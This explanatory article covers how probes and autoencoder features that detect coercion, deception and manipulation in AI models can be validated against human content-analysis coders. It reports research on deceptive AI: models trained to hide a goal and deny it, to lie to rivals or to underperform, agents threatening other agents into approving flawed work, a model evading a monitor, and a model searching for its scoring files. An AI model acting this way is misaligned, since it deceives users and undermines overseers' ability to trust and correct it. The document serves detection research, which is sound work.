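# Checking AI concept detectors for coercion, deception and manipulation against human coders

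## What are concept detectors and content analysis?

A concept detector is any method that turns the internal activity of an AI language model into a score for a named concept, such as coercion, deception or manipulation. AI developers use detectors to catch people misusing a model and the model itself misbehaving. Content analysis is a much older social science method in which trained people, called coders, sort texts into categories by written rules. A researcher can use it to measure, say, how much violence a season of television contains, and a colleague who applies the same rules should get a similar count. A detector and a human coder can both label the same message, so researchers can check whether the labels match and consider what any disagreement means.

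### From activations to a flag

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to neural activity in a brain, because they encode what the model is working on but are hard for people to read.

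The simplest tool for getting a concept out of activations is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations with labelled examples of the concept. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. A constant goes on top, and usually a squashing function that maps the total to somewhere between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

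The x's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. Someone then picks a threshold, and any score above it becomes a flag.

For example, one employee might write to another, "It would be a shame if your manager saw the March invoices." If the model represented this message with only three numbers, 0.9, −0.4 and 1.2, and a probe for coercion had the weights 1.5, 0.5 and 1.0 and the constant −1.0, the weighted sum would be 1.35 − 0.20 + 1.20 = 2.35. Adding the constant gives 1.35, which the squashing function turns into a score of 0.79. The probe would therefore flag the message at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8.

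The weights come from training. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, trained linear probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. For the ambition probe, they ran 11,854 short texts, half with the concept and half without, through several models and let an optimiser adjust the weights until the probe separated the two halves. One of the models, Llama-3-8B, has 4,096 numbers per token at each of its 32 layers, so a full-size probe on it has 4,096 weights. They then applied the ambition probe to longer stories word by word. Its output rose above the 0.5 threshold when the new words implied ambition and dropped back once the story had moved on.

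A message has many tokens, so a probe also needs a rule for combining them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compare several in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Averaging is the simplest, but a short harmful passage in a long document barely changes the average, so one of their designs relies on the highest-scoring tokens instead. Their probes are built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs on its public Gemini models. A probe adds almost no cost because the model computes its activations anyway, whereas having a second, equally capable language model read every conversation could double the cost.

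In geometric terms, 4,096 numbers are a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. The weights pick out a direction in that space, and the score depends on how far along that direction the point lies. The idea that models represent concepts in this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, find evidence for it with some concepts and against it with others (some models arrange the days of the week in a circle), and argue that the claim only makes sense for a stated model, layer, concept and dataset. They also warn against reading too much into a probe that works, since it shows that the activations carry information about the concept but not that the model uses that information when it writes its answer. Testing whether the model uses it requires an experiment that alters the activations and looks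 for a change in the output.

### Features that get their names afterwards

A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels and, unlike a probe, doesn't start from a concept that somebody has chosen. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) defines an autoencoder as a network that learns to reproduce its input. A sparse autoencoder must rebuild each activation from a few directions, called features, drawn from a very large set, so nearly all features are zero for any given token. The set is large because models seem to represent more concepts in their activations than those activations have numbers, so each number takes part in many concepts.

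At that point nobody knows what a feature stands for. A common procedure is to show a language model the passages on which the feature activates, together with the tokens that it makes more or less likely to come next, and ask for a short description. This description becomes the feature's label, but it can be inaccurate. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) looks at the features active on "growing" in the phrase "growing grim about the mouth". One had a label about physical action or exertion, which hardly fits. Judging by the passages that activated it most strongly, the feature seemed to represent verbs that go with a body part. Researchers do score such labels, but they may use another language model to do it. In the test suite behind *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), a model tries to predict which passages activate the feature, and its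 accuracy is the score. Newer tools describe an activation in whole sentences instead of a label, and Anthropic warns that these sentences sometimes contain invented details.

Developers already act on feature names. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card (a safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. The company had matched features to a list of concepts that included deception and unsafe behaviour. It flagged any sampled training transcript on which a feature's peak activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. One flag came from a feature named "strategic manipulation", which activated while the model searched a file system for anything related to how its task was scored. An ordinary reader might call that snooping or cheating before calling it manipulation. Anthropic's pipeline dealt with part of the problem by discarding groups of flags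 where the model was only reading about a concept, or writing fiction in which a character invoked it.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a detector checks 200 messages for coercion and, for now, that we already know which 40 are coercive. Each message falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is coercive and whether the detector flags it.

| | Coercion present | Coercion absent | Total |
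|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| Detector does not flag | 8 | 144 | 152 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

A unit is a stretch of text that gets one label, in this case a message. Recall is the share of true cases that the detector flags, here 32 of 40, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of units without the concept that it flags anyway, here 16 of 160, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged units that are true cases, here 32 of 48, or 67%. Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated from a single column of the table. Precision is calculated from the top row, which includes both columns, so it also depends on how many of the messages are coercive.

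Many papers report plain accuracy, the share of all units that the detector labels correctly. Accuracy would be 88% here, but a detector that never flagged anything would get 80%. Accuracy is easier to interpret on data like those of Abdelwahab and colleagues, where the concept is present in half the texts and guessing gets 50%.

A detector's false positive rate depends on which harmless texts it is tested on. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged between 29% and 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. The same probes might flag a much smaller share of everyday conversation.

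All these figures also depend on the chosen threshold, whereas the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen coercive message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from highest to lowest.

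One table doesn't determine the AUROC, but it does limit the range. The 200 messages make 40 × 160 = 6,400 pairs of a coercive and a harmless message. In 32 × 144 = 4,608 pairs, the detector flags only the coercive message, so it must have ranked the two correctly. In 8 × 16 = 128 pairs, it flags only the harmless message, so it must have ranked them wrongly. The other 1,664 pairs could be ranked either way, so the AUROC is between 0.72 and 0.98. A high AUROC means that the detector ranks messages well, but a user still has to find a threshold that works on the messages at hand. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, the probes kept a similar AUROC when the researchers moved them to related models, but a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another.

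### Content analysis

Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote one of the main textbooks on content analysis. Its 2004 edition, excerpted in AcaWiki's *Content analysis*, defines the method as a technique for making "replicable and valid inferences from texts" to the contexts in which people use them. "Replicable" means that other people following the same procedure should get the same result. "Inferences" are conclusions about something beyond the words on the page, such as what a propagandist is planning or what viewers are likely to take from a programme.

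Content analysis goes back to about 1900, and Krippendorff's *Validity in Content Analysis* (1980) traces it to arguments among journalists over the quality of the press. For decades it mostly meant counting. Franzosi's *Content Analysis Introduction* quotes the political scientist Harold Lasswell and two co-authors, who in 1952 saw no reason to do content analysis unless the question was quantitative. During the Second World War, government institutions studied more enemy propaganda than a single scholar could handle, and by the 1960s teams with hired coders were doing the analysis.

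One of those teams worked on a large study of television violence commissioned by the US Surgeon General. Krippendorff (2019) recalls in *The Changing Landscape of Content Analysis* that there was no clear definition of where violence starts, and that coders often found it hard to tell the aggressor from the victim. Anyone coding coercion will recognise these problems. Congress was planning hearings and broadcasters were profiting from violent programmes, so the team knew that critics would dismiss any finding that wasn't solid. Krippendorff devised a measure of agreement between coders for the study, now known as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

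The core of the procedure is a codebook, which contains the written definitions, decision rules and examples that coders follow. Coders differ in education and experience, and people notice what they are disposed to notice. According to *Misinformation in Italian Online Mental Health Communities During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the codebook and training are meant to reduce this selective perception enough that different coders record the same content in the same way.

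*Examining Chinese Users' Feedback Comments on HIV Self-testing Kits From e-Commerce Platforms* describes a typical coding process. Three coders practised with the codebook on 50 comments, then each coded the same 50 new comments alone. The researchers calculated agreement, brought the coders together to settle their differences, and revised the codebook. They did this three times, adding a category along the way. By the end, alpha was between 0.79 and 1.00 on all nine categories (1 is perfect agreement). Once agreement was this high, the coders divided up the main body of comments, about 600 each and 1,857 in all.

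### Reliability, validity and two meanings of "latent"

In those trial rounds, the three coders established reliability, meaning that independent measurements of the same units gave nearly the same result. Validity is whether the result means what the researcher takes it to mean. If a codebook told coders to mark a threat wherever the words "or else" appear, they would agree almost perfectly, but they would all miss the message about the invoices. Unreliable codes can't be consistently valid, because when two coders disagree about whether a message is a threat, at least one of them is wrong.

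Coders can also agree without producing any useful information. Krippendorff compares useless data to a television screen that shows either white noise, when coding is random, or one uniform colour, when coders never see a difference. In the second case, the coders agree 100% of the time.

A trained detector always returns the same score for the same activations, but this reliability may not hold when the detector is retrained. Kramár and colleagues found high variance between probes that differed only in their random starting point, particularly among the more complex designs.

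Content analysts also distinguish manifest from latent content. Manifest content is what researchers can tabulate directly, such as an article's length or whether certain words appear. Latent content is implicit and requires interpretation; *Analyzing the Social Construction of Media Claims* gives political slant and an author's motives as examples. The threat in the invoice message is entirely latent, because the message contains no threatening word. A threatening word can also appear where there is no threat, as in "The clouds threaten rain." Much of what people mean by coercion, deception and manipulation is latent.

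Machine-learning researchers use "latent" in an unrelated sense. A model's "latent space" is the space of its internal numbers, which are latent only because they appear in neither the input nor the output. A detector can therefore read from latent space and still respond to manifest content. For example, Abdelwahab and colleagues averaged the numbers that Llama-3-8B assigns to words before any layer has related the words to one another, and a probe on that average still recognised ambition with 87% accuracy. Vocabulary alone seems to have been enough to identify the concept in most of their short texts. In the longer stories, the averages no longer tracked the concept, even when they were taken from a deeper layer.

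### Why check one against the other?

A detector's name is a claim about meaning. A safety reviewer who sees "strategic manipulation" beside a transcript will expect to find manipulation in it, but nothing in the weights or the autoencoder guarantees that it is there. Content analysts have seen similar claims before. Krippendorff thought developers' claims that their software could "mine concepts" or "extract content from texts" were questionable and needed critical examination before anyone relied on them. He held that texts have no qualities independent of their readers. On that view, claims about what a text means must eventually be tested against readers' judgments, and the established way to do this is to have independent coders apply a codebook and then to check their agreement.

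Human coders see only the text, which limits them as a check on probes, because probes read activations to catch what the text conceals. Abdelwahab and colleagues argue against having a language model read the output instead for the same reason: when the monitored model is trying to mislead, its words are poor evidence of what it is computing. This argument is strongest for deception. But a probe still depends on someone's reading of texts, because it learns its concept from labelled examples. In their own study, language models wrote and labelled the examples, and students hand-coded 360 to 600 texts per concept to check the labels. The researchers describe some of those texts as quite subjective, and they do not know how much error the labelling introduced.

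## What should a detector's output be compared with?

Suppose a customer asks why an order is late, and an employee asks an AI model to draft the reply. The employee pastes in an email in which the supplier blames a storm, but an attachment further up shows that there was no storm and the supplier forgot the order. The model's draft repeats the storm story. If a deception detector flags this conversation, it may have picked up on the supplier's lie in the text the model reads, or on the deceptive content in the draft the model writes. It may also have picked up on the model's own belief or intent, if the model registered that the story was false and wrote it anyway.

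A detector's criterion is the set of labels that researchers check it against, and each of these targets needs its own criterion. Trained coders can label the supplier's email and the draft, because the attachment shows that the story is false. They can't label the model's belief, because the transcript could be the same whether the model overlooked the attachment or set out to mislead the customer.

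Coding what a model writes still takes care. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give an example from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie and then checks each response against one stated fact. The staff of a church know about a rodent infestation, and a visitor asks whether they are aware of any rodents. The model said yes but invented reassuring details, such as that the rodents never came near the sanctuary. MASK labelled the response honest because the staff did know about the rodents. An LLM judge (a language model prompted to label text) was given the whole transcript and labelled it deceptive. Smith and his co-authors found that the judge's labels generally had low agreement with MASK's, and when they read the transcripts themselves, they often agreed with the judge. A better codebook could fix this, since the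 transcript contains everything a coder needs.

### When two labels coincide

Whether a model was told to lie and whether it lied are separate labels, but researchers often use the first as a shortcut. They tell the model to lie in some conversations and label all of those as deceptive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that keeping such labels separate can matter a lot. In the paper's game, the model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. A model that plays well tells an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one.

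With an ally, the true bit and the answer that the game prescribes are always the same. A researcher who trains a probe on ally conversations alone might call it a truth probe, but the training data would be identical for a probe of the prescribed answer. With a rival the two labels are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1. Jayabahu used rewards to train a version of the model Gemma-2-9B that lied to rivals every time. On rival conversations, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Anyone who saw only the 0.006 might conclude that the model had hidden or lost the truth. It hadn't, because a probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000. (That probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the better labels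 may not explain the whole improvement.)

Two other models in the study gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, so roughly half of what they told rivals was true. A researcher who labelled every rival conversation as a lie would have mislabelled about half of them. Comparing each answer with the bit prevents that error, but it shows only whether the answer was false, not what the model believed.

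### Why intent is hard to label

Smith and colleagues focus mainly on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. A model that did this could behave well in safety tests and badly afterwards. They argue that nobody has a set of examples that can confidently be labelled as strategic deception, and that this lack limits progress in the field more than any weakness in the detectors.

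Deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. A stick insect deceives predators with its body, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner thinks it needs. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, acts on what she expects her opponent to believe. One way to tell these apart is to change what the audience believes and see whether the behaviour changes too. If the dog keeps whining at an openly sceptical owner, it is probably following a habit.

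Language models can have habits like the dog's. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers to any user called Alice, and its transcripts are full of false statements, but nothing in them suggests that the model is trying to make Alice believe anything. A harder case is a model that summarised loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have planned to get past the monitor, or the rewards may have just reinforced a way of writing. A coder would see the same slanted summary either way. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a review of deception benchmarks, considers strategic deception harder to measure than false output because measuring it requires detecting that the model is pursuing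 a goal.

Role-play causes a second problem. In another MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who guards classified documents and has reason to hide a possible breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, but it wrote the reply as a scene from a novel, with "posture ramrod straight" and adrenaline. MASK would mark this as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone, just as an actor isn't lying on stage. When they asked several models whether prompts like these were likely to occur in real use, most found most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real users. Gemini often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written the MASK prompts. This evidence is only suggestive, since a model may consider whether a scenario is realistic only because it was asked.

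A model may also say something false because it is following instructions. Smith and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses. The user said the correct answer would help him build a bioweapon and asked for a single letter in reply. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt his plan. A coder who saw only the letter would record a lie, although the explanation makes the answer look more like a clumsy refusal.

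Prompts can also change what a model believes, so what looks like a lie may be a mistake. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini then said it was Qwen, which is false and contradicts what it says without the prompt. They could get it to say otherwise only through long interrogation with convincing evidence, or with contrived prompts. When the prompt instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", telling the model to stop role-playing was enough. They conclude that the plain instruction probably changed the model's belief about itself. If so, it would be wrong to label its answer a lie, and a detector would be right not to flag it.

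We need to define "belief" before we can test any of this. Smith and colleagues take the practical view that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. An observer who knows two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions can often work out the third. For example, we can guess what an animal wants and then infer what it believes from what it does. This is harder with a language model, because we are unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, and in an ordinary chat all it does is write text.

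Looking inside the model may not show whether it is being deceptive either. In *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, Angelou and Smith (2025) point out that "deceptive" describes a system in terms of beliefs and goals, whereas research on model internals describes mechanisms. One deceptive intent need not correspond to one internal variable. A chess program can rank one move above another without any single component storing that ranking, because it comes out of the whole search. Some concepts do seem to have a simple counterpart in the activations (Angelou and Smith mention a direction that makes models refuse requests), but they see no reason to assume that deception does.

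### Five ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds. They think all of them are useful and none is sufficient.

One option is to take labels from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If the reasoning states a plan to deceive, the label is almost certainly correct. But this method will label as honest any deception that the model doesn't write down. A detector that only responds to words about deceiving people would then get a perfect score, and the test wouldn't show whether it can detect unwritten deception. More capable models may need less written reasoning, or learn to leave out the parts that reveal deception.

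Another approach is to fine-tune a model to hold some belief and deny it. Such deliberately flawed models are known as model organisms. Fine-tuning shapes what a model says, so researchers still have to show that it holds the belief. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of existing model organisms for the UK's AI Security Institute and found limited evidence that the models believed what they were supposedly lying about. For instance, one model that was meant to believe its user was a woman assumed the user was a man 23% of the time on new tasks.

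Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 model organisms and discarded any of the models' responses in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. They checked some of the results indirectly, for example by having a model with a secret belief about the user's gender translate sentences into French, where word endings can reveal the belief. On such tasks, the models built on one base model acted on the trained belief in 60% of cases, and those built on the other did so in 78%.

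Detectors that had worked on models instructed to lie did much worse on these. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing gives 0.50. The median for an established type of deception probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52. A new probe, which reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. An LLM judge that read the chain of thought reached 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had selected for beliefs that show up there. They acknowledge that the whole approach is circular, because demonstrating a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection, so a test can only include lies that somebody has found a way to detect.

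A third workaround is to study deception in the wild, particularly in agents that use tools, because an action can contradict a statement in a way that further statements cannot. But such cases are messier and have more competing explanations. In late 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that current models didn't deceive strategically in natural settings at all. There are now more cases to study. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) refers to several recent incidents in which autonomous agents tried to mislead people, apparently aware that their overseers would object, though that awareness remains uncertain.

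Detectors trained on simple cases may generalise to strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that nobody can check it without labelled examples of strategic deception, and a developer would want such a check before halting a deployment because of an alarm.

The last workaround is to ignore intent and look for statements that the model believes to be false. These are much easier to elicit, and any model that lies outright must make them. But the target still depends on what the model believes, so the earlier problems remain. It is unclear whether lines in a role-play count as such statements. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger phrase may believe that its answer is wrong, or may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right.

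### Knowing falsehoods

Hollinsworth and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation FAR.AI, choose this last option and try to make it precise. In their terms, a transcript contains a knowing falsehood if the model's final response asserts at least one statement that the model believes to be false. Intent plays no part, and misleading statements that are true don't count. They accept any one of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

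- The context contains clear evidence for it, such as a tool result that states it.
- The model says it with high probability in a neutral setting, and says the opposite when the researchers add a pressure or incentive that they would expect, given its training, to have this effect.
- The model performs well on training data that it could only have mastered by internalising it.

A falsehood is contextual if the first kind of evidence establishes the model's belief, because the transcript is then enough to label it. All other knowing falsehoods are introspective, and labelling them takes further knowledge about the model. The researchers treat well-known facts almost like contextual evidence, since any competent model knows them. Coders can therefore help mainly with contextual falsehoods, such as the draft about the storm, which they could label by finding the attachment. This assumes that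 the model took in the attachment, which is a safer assumption when the model is capable and the conversation is short.

Coders can't tell from a transcript whether a model is lying when it denies having a hidden goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues took two model organisms that both deny having a particular goal, though only one of them is lying. They removed the chain of thought, so that the two sets of transcripts had an identical structure, and ran a probe on the activations. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. At a threshold the researchers had set on other data, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. Coders reading the same transcripts would have had no evidence to distinguish the two. If they had labelled every denial as honest, a perfect detector would have disagreed with them about every lie.

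Two models with different training could differ in other ways that a probe might pick up. A further experiment largely avoids this problem by using a single model. The researchers trained it to steer enterprise customers towards renting computer chips from Bird Labs, a fictional company, and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with free-tier customers. One line of the system prompt gives the customer's tier. After training, the model recommended Bird Labs in response to 158 of enterprise customers' 159 test questions about chips, and none of free-tier customers' 159. When asked, it denied having this goal to both groups, which was a lie to enterprise customers but true for free-tier ones. With the threshold set to flag 2% of honest denials of other goals, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free-tier customers. Neither the topic of Bird Labs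 nor the word "enterprise" can explain this pattern by itself.

The probe did less well on the other model organisms. Across all eight, it caught a median of 40% of lies at the same 2% setting. A much simpler method, asking the model whether it had responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities of its two possible answers, did about as well. The probe did worst on a model trained to do badly at mathematics in English and deny it, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this model may not believe it has the hidden behaviour when nothing in the conversation brings it up. As evidence, they report that the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the previous turn contained an example of the behaviour, and that a different tool for reading activations also did worst on this model. They may be right, but the argument is risky, because if a low score can always be explained by a missing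 belief, no result could count against the probe.

Hollinsworth and colleagues say that their definition avoids many of the problems that Smith and colleagues raised, but not all. Testing a belief in a neutral setting assumes that the belief stays the same when the setting changes, and the example in which Gemini took the role of Qwen suggests that it may not. Their labels for hidden-goal lies also relied on a monitor that read the chain of thought, so the circularity that Cooney and colleagues described remains. The definition does give other researchers rules that they can apply and dispute, much as coders do with a codebook.

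### People as lie detectors

Evidence on human liars suggests that even careful readers may not reliably tell when a model is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had mostly watched or listened to strangers for about a minute. On average, the judges classified 54% of statements correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. Average accuracy in the 292 groups ranged from 31% to 73%. Judges who had only video did worse than the rest, but those who read transcripts did not differ significantly from those who had sound, with or without video. The lack of a voice and a face therefore doesn't explain why readers are poor at catching lies.

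If judges with these accuracy rates labeled 100 lies and 100 truths, they would label 47 of the lies and 61 of the truths correctly. A perfect detector compared with their labels would agree with them on 108 of the 200 statements, or 54%. A detector that made exactly the same mistakes as the judges would agree with them on all 200.

Bond and DePaulo's average doesn't apply directly to coders with a codebook, because the meta-analysis excluded judges who had been trained for the experiment and those who used systematic aids, including one established scheme for coding the content of statements. It also concerns human liars, and a model's lies may read differently. The average is still a good reason to ask coders whether a statement contradicts something they can look up, rather than whether it sounds like a lie.

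### Matching the criterion to the claim

Which labels to use depends on what someone wants to claim about the detector.

| Claim: the detector picks up ... | Suitable criterion | Does disagreement with coders count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| deception in the text that the model reads | Coders' labels for that text | Yes, if the coders are reliable and have the relevant facts |
| deceptive content in what the model writes | Coders' labels, based on the full transcript with instructions and tool results | Yes, on the same conditions |
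| statements that the model believes to be false | The transcript for contextual falsehoods; neutral questioning or known training for introspective ones | Yes for contextual falsehoods, no for introspective ones |
| an intent to deceive | Experiments that vary what the audience believes or what the model stands to gain | Not by itself, and no criterion is well established |

Some users don't need the claims about belief and intent. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors, that they will be one useful auditing tool among many, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. A detector may fulfil the weak hope if it helps to catch bad behaviour, even if it responds to misbehaviour in general rather than lying in particular. Researchers can label behaviour without settling what the model believed. The strong hope requires evidence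 of belief, and Cooney and colleagues consider that hope far out of reach for current methods.

A developer who claims to detect a model's beliefs can't dismiss every disagreement with coders by saying that they see only text. Coders can find conversations in which the model reads about someone else's lie and then answers truthfully, and which include the facts needed to check the answer. If the detector fires as often on these as on the model's own falsehoods, it is responding to deception as a topic, and coders can show this without knowing what the model believes.

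## How do you get human codes worth comparing with?

If two coders disagree about whether a message is coercive, no detector can agree with both of them. Content analysts therefore test their rules on people before they rely on the codes. They define the concept, choose the unit to code, and write down what counts and what doesn't. Then, in the cycle described earlier, coders work alone and discuss their differences only after the researchers have measured agreement. Kimberly Neuendorf, who wrote a guidebook to content analysis, called its measures "useless" unless researchers establish reliability. *Content Analysis in Mass Communication* (Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken, 2002) quotes her and gives practical rules for most of these steps.

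### A codebook for coercion

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can persuade, deceive or coerce other agents, mostly into approving flawed work. It defines coercion as one agent changing another's incentives "by threatening and imposing costs", so that the target changes its behaviour to avoid them. Persuasion uses arguments and framing without lies or threats, while deception gives the target false information.

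Coders can't apply this definition as it stands, because they often can't see why a target complied. In the oversight experiments, 943 approvals followed a threat. The approval messages contained 71 sentences that mentioned the threats or their consequences, and none gave them as a reason to approve. The arguments that came with the threat may have convinced the approving agent, or the agent may have used those arguments to save face. A codebook can avoid this problem by covering attempts at coercion, whether or not they work.

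It also has to settle who would cause the harm. Smith, Guo and colleagues asked their annotators about threats in two places, with slightly different rules. Under the first rules, an agent made a threat if it stated that a refusal would have negative consequences for the other agent or a third party. The second rules excluded pressure "without a harm Agent A would cause", where Agent A is the one applying the pressure. A prediction that a colleague will lose her job if the report is rejected could therefore count as a threat under the first rules but not the second.

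One way to make such a judgment easier is to carve up the coding into smaller steps, as *Taming our wild data*, a paper on coding discourse, recommends. For coercion, coders could answer four questions about each message:

1. Does the message state or imply a cost to the recipient or someone else?
2. Would the sender cause that cost, or get someone else to?
3. Does the cost depend on what the recipient does?
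4. Is the sender making the threat, rather than reporting one?

The message counts as coercion only if all four answers are yes. When two coders disagree, their answers show which questions they disagreed on. The earlier example, "It would be a shame if your manager saw the March invoices," clearly implies a bad consequence, but the answers to the second and third questions depend on the messages before it. It is a threat if the sender had just asked for a favour, but probably not if the two people were laughing about a typing error.

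The rules matter most for messages that resemble coercion. Suppose the sender wants a colleague to approve a payment.

| Neighbouring concept | Borderline message | Coercion? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | "Everyone else has signed. Do you really want to be the one holding this up?" | No | Social pressure is not enough without a cost that the sender would cause. |
| Deception | "I recorded our meeting, and HR gets the recording unless you sign." (There is no recording.) | Yes | A bluff is still a threat. Code the false claim separately. |
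| Warning | "If you don't sign by Friday, the supplier will drop us and your team will lose its bonus." | No | The sender predicts the cost but wouldn't cause it. |
| Quoted threat | "Marco says he'll report you to HR unless you sign. I thought you should know." | No | The sender passes on a threat without adopting it. Mark it as a quoted threat. |

The bluff is both coercive and deceptive, so coders who could pick only one label would have to choose arbitrarily. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to using a text-coding program to measure agreement between coders, requires codes to be mutually exclusive only within the same domain of meaning. Coercion and deception can be separate domains, with coders answering yes or no for each.

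Coders mark quoted threats separately because only some detectors should respond to them. A detector should respond to Marco's threat if it is meant to pick up coercion anywhere in the text, but not if it is meant to pick up only coercion by the sender. With the separate mark, researchers can run the comparison both ways without recoding anything.

Routine sanctions may deserve a mark too. A manager who writes "Finish the training by Friday or I'll have your account locked" meets all four conditions, yet many readers wouldn't call that coercion. Smith, Guo and colleagues had the same difficulty with Anthropic's Claude models, which almost never made threats in the oversight experiments but did use tools that could punish the reviewer. When they did, they nearly always logged the review as blocking a software release, a routine step that the researchers consider "at most ambiguously coercive".

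Examples help coders, but they can also change what a rule means. Researchers in one study used an LLM judge to label influence techniques, then read 48 cases in which annotators had disagreed with its label. Twelve were clear errors by the judge, and almost all the rest came from ambiguous rules. For three persuasion techniques, the examples were somewhat broader than the definitions, and the judge tended to follow the examples while the annotators tended to follow the definitions. At least for an LLM judge, it is safer to keep the examples and check each one against the written definition than to leave them out. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) warn in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* that a model without concrete anchors may fall back on surface features such as fluent or promotional language.

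### Choosing the unit

The unit that coders label has to be long enough to contain the evidence. One form of coercion in *Inter-Agent Influence* is escalation, in which an agent imposes costs in at least two turns of a conversation. Coders who label single messages can't identify it, however good their instructions are. But if they label whole conversations, a yes may refer to a single veiled threat in forty messages, and nobody will know which message the coder meant.

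Na, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses*, had to make this choice for psychological defences, the often automatic ways people manage distress. They coded individual utterances written by people seeking emotional support. The clinical scale they started from distinguishes about thirty defence mechanisms, but identifying one takes evidence from many situations, which a single utterance rarely provides, so they coded seven broader levels instead. They also added one label for utterances with no defence and another for utterances that need more information. The second label applies to 35 of the 2,336 utterances. A coercion codebook needs a similar label for the invoice message when coders see it without context.

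Their coders could read the dialogue only up to and including the current utterance. The same restriction makes sense when checking a detector. Most language models process text from left to right, so the activations for a message can reflect only that message and what came before it. If the sender writes "only joking!" two messages later, a coder who has read that has information the detector didn't have.

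Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) say in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* that units should be independent of one another. A coder who misreads a quarrel may get all twenty messages taken from it wrong, so drawing one message from each of twenty conversations tests a codebook better.

### From token scores to one score per unit

A coder gives a message one code, so the comparison depends on the rule for combining a detector's token scores. For a message whose n tokens score s₁, s₂, … , sₙ, three simple rules are common:

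- last token: S = sₙ
- mean: S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n
- maximum: S = the largest of s₁, … , sₙ

The message "Thanks for the draft. Sign today or HR hears about Lisbon. Have a lovely weekend!" has 18 tokens if each word and punctuation mark counts as one. Suppose the seven words of the threat score 0.9 each and the other eleven tokens score 0.1 each. A second 18-token message, about the weather, mentions clouds that "threaten" rain. The word "threaten" scores 0.8 and every other token scores 0.1. The threshold is 0.5.

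| Message | Coder's label | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat between pleasantries | Coercion | 0.10, no flag | 0.41, no flag | 0.90, flag |
| Clouds that threaten rain | No coercion | 0.10, no flag | 0.14, no flag | 0.80, flag |

The detector's token scores are the same in every column. Under one rule, it agrees with the coder about the threat but not the weather, while under the other two it agrees about the weather but not the threat. Someone who saw only the final flags might blame the detector or the coder for a disagreement caused by the rule that turns scores into flags.

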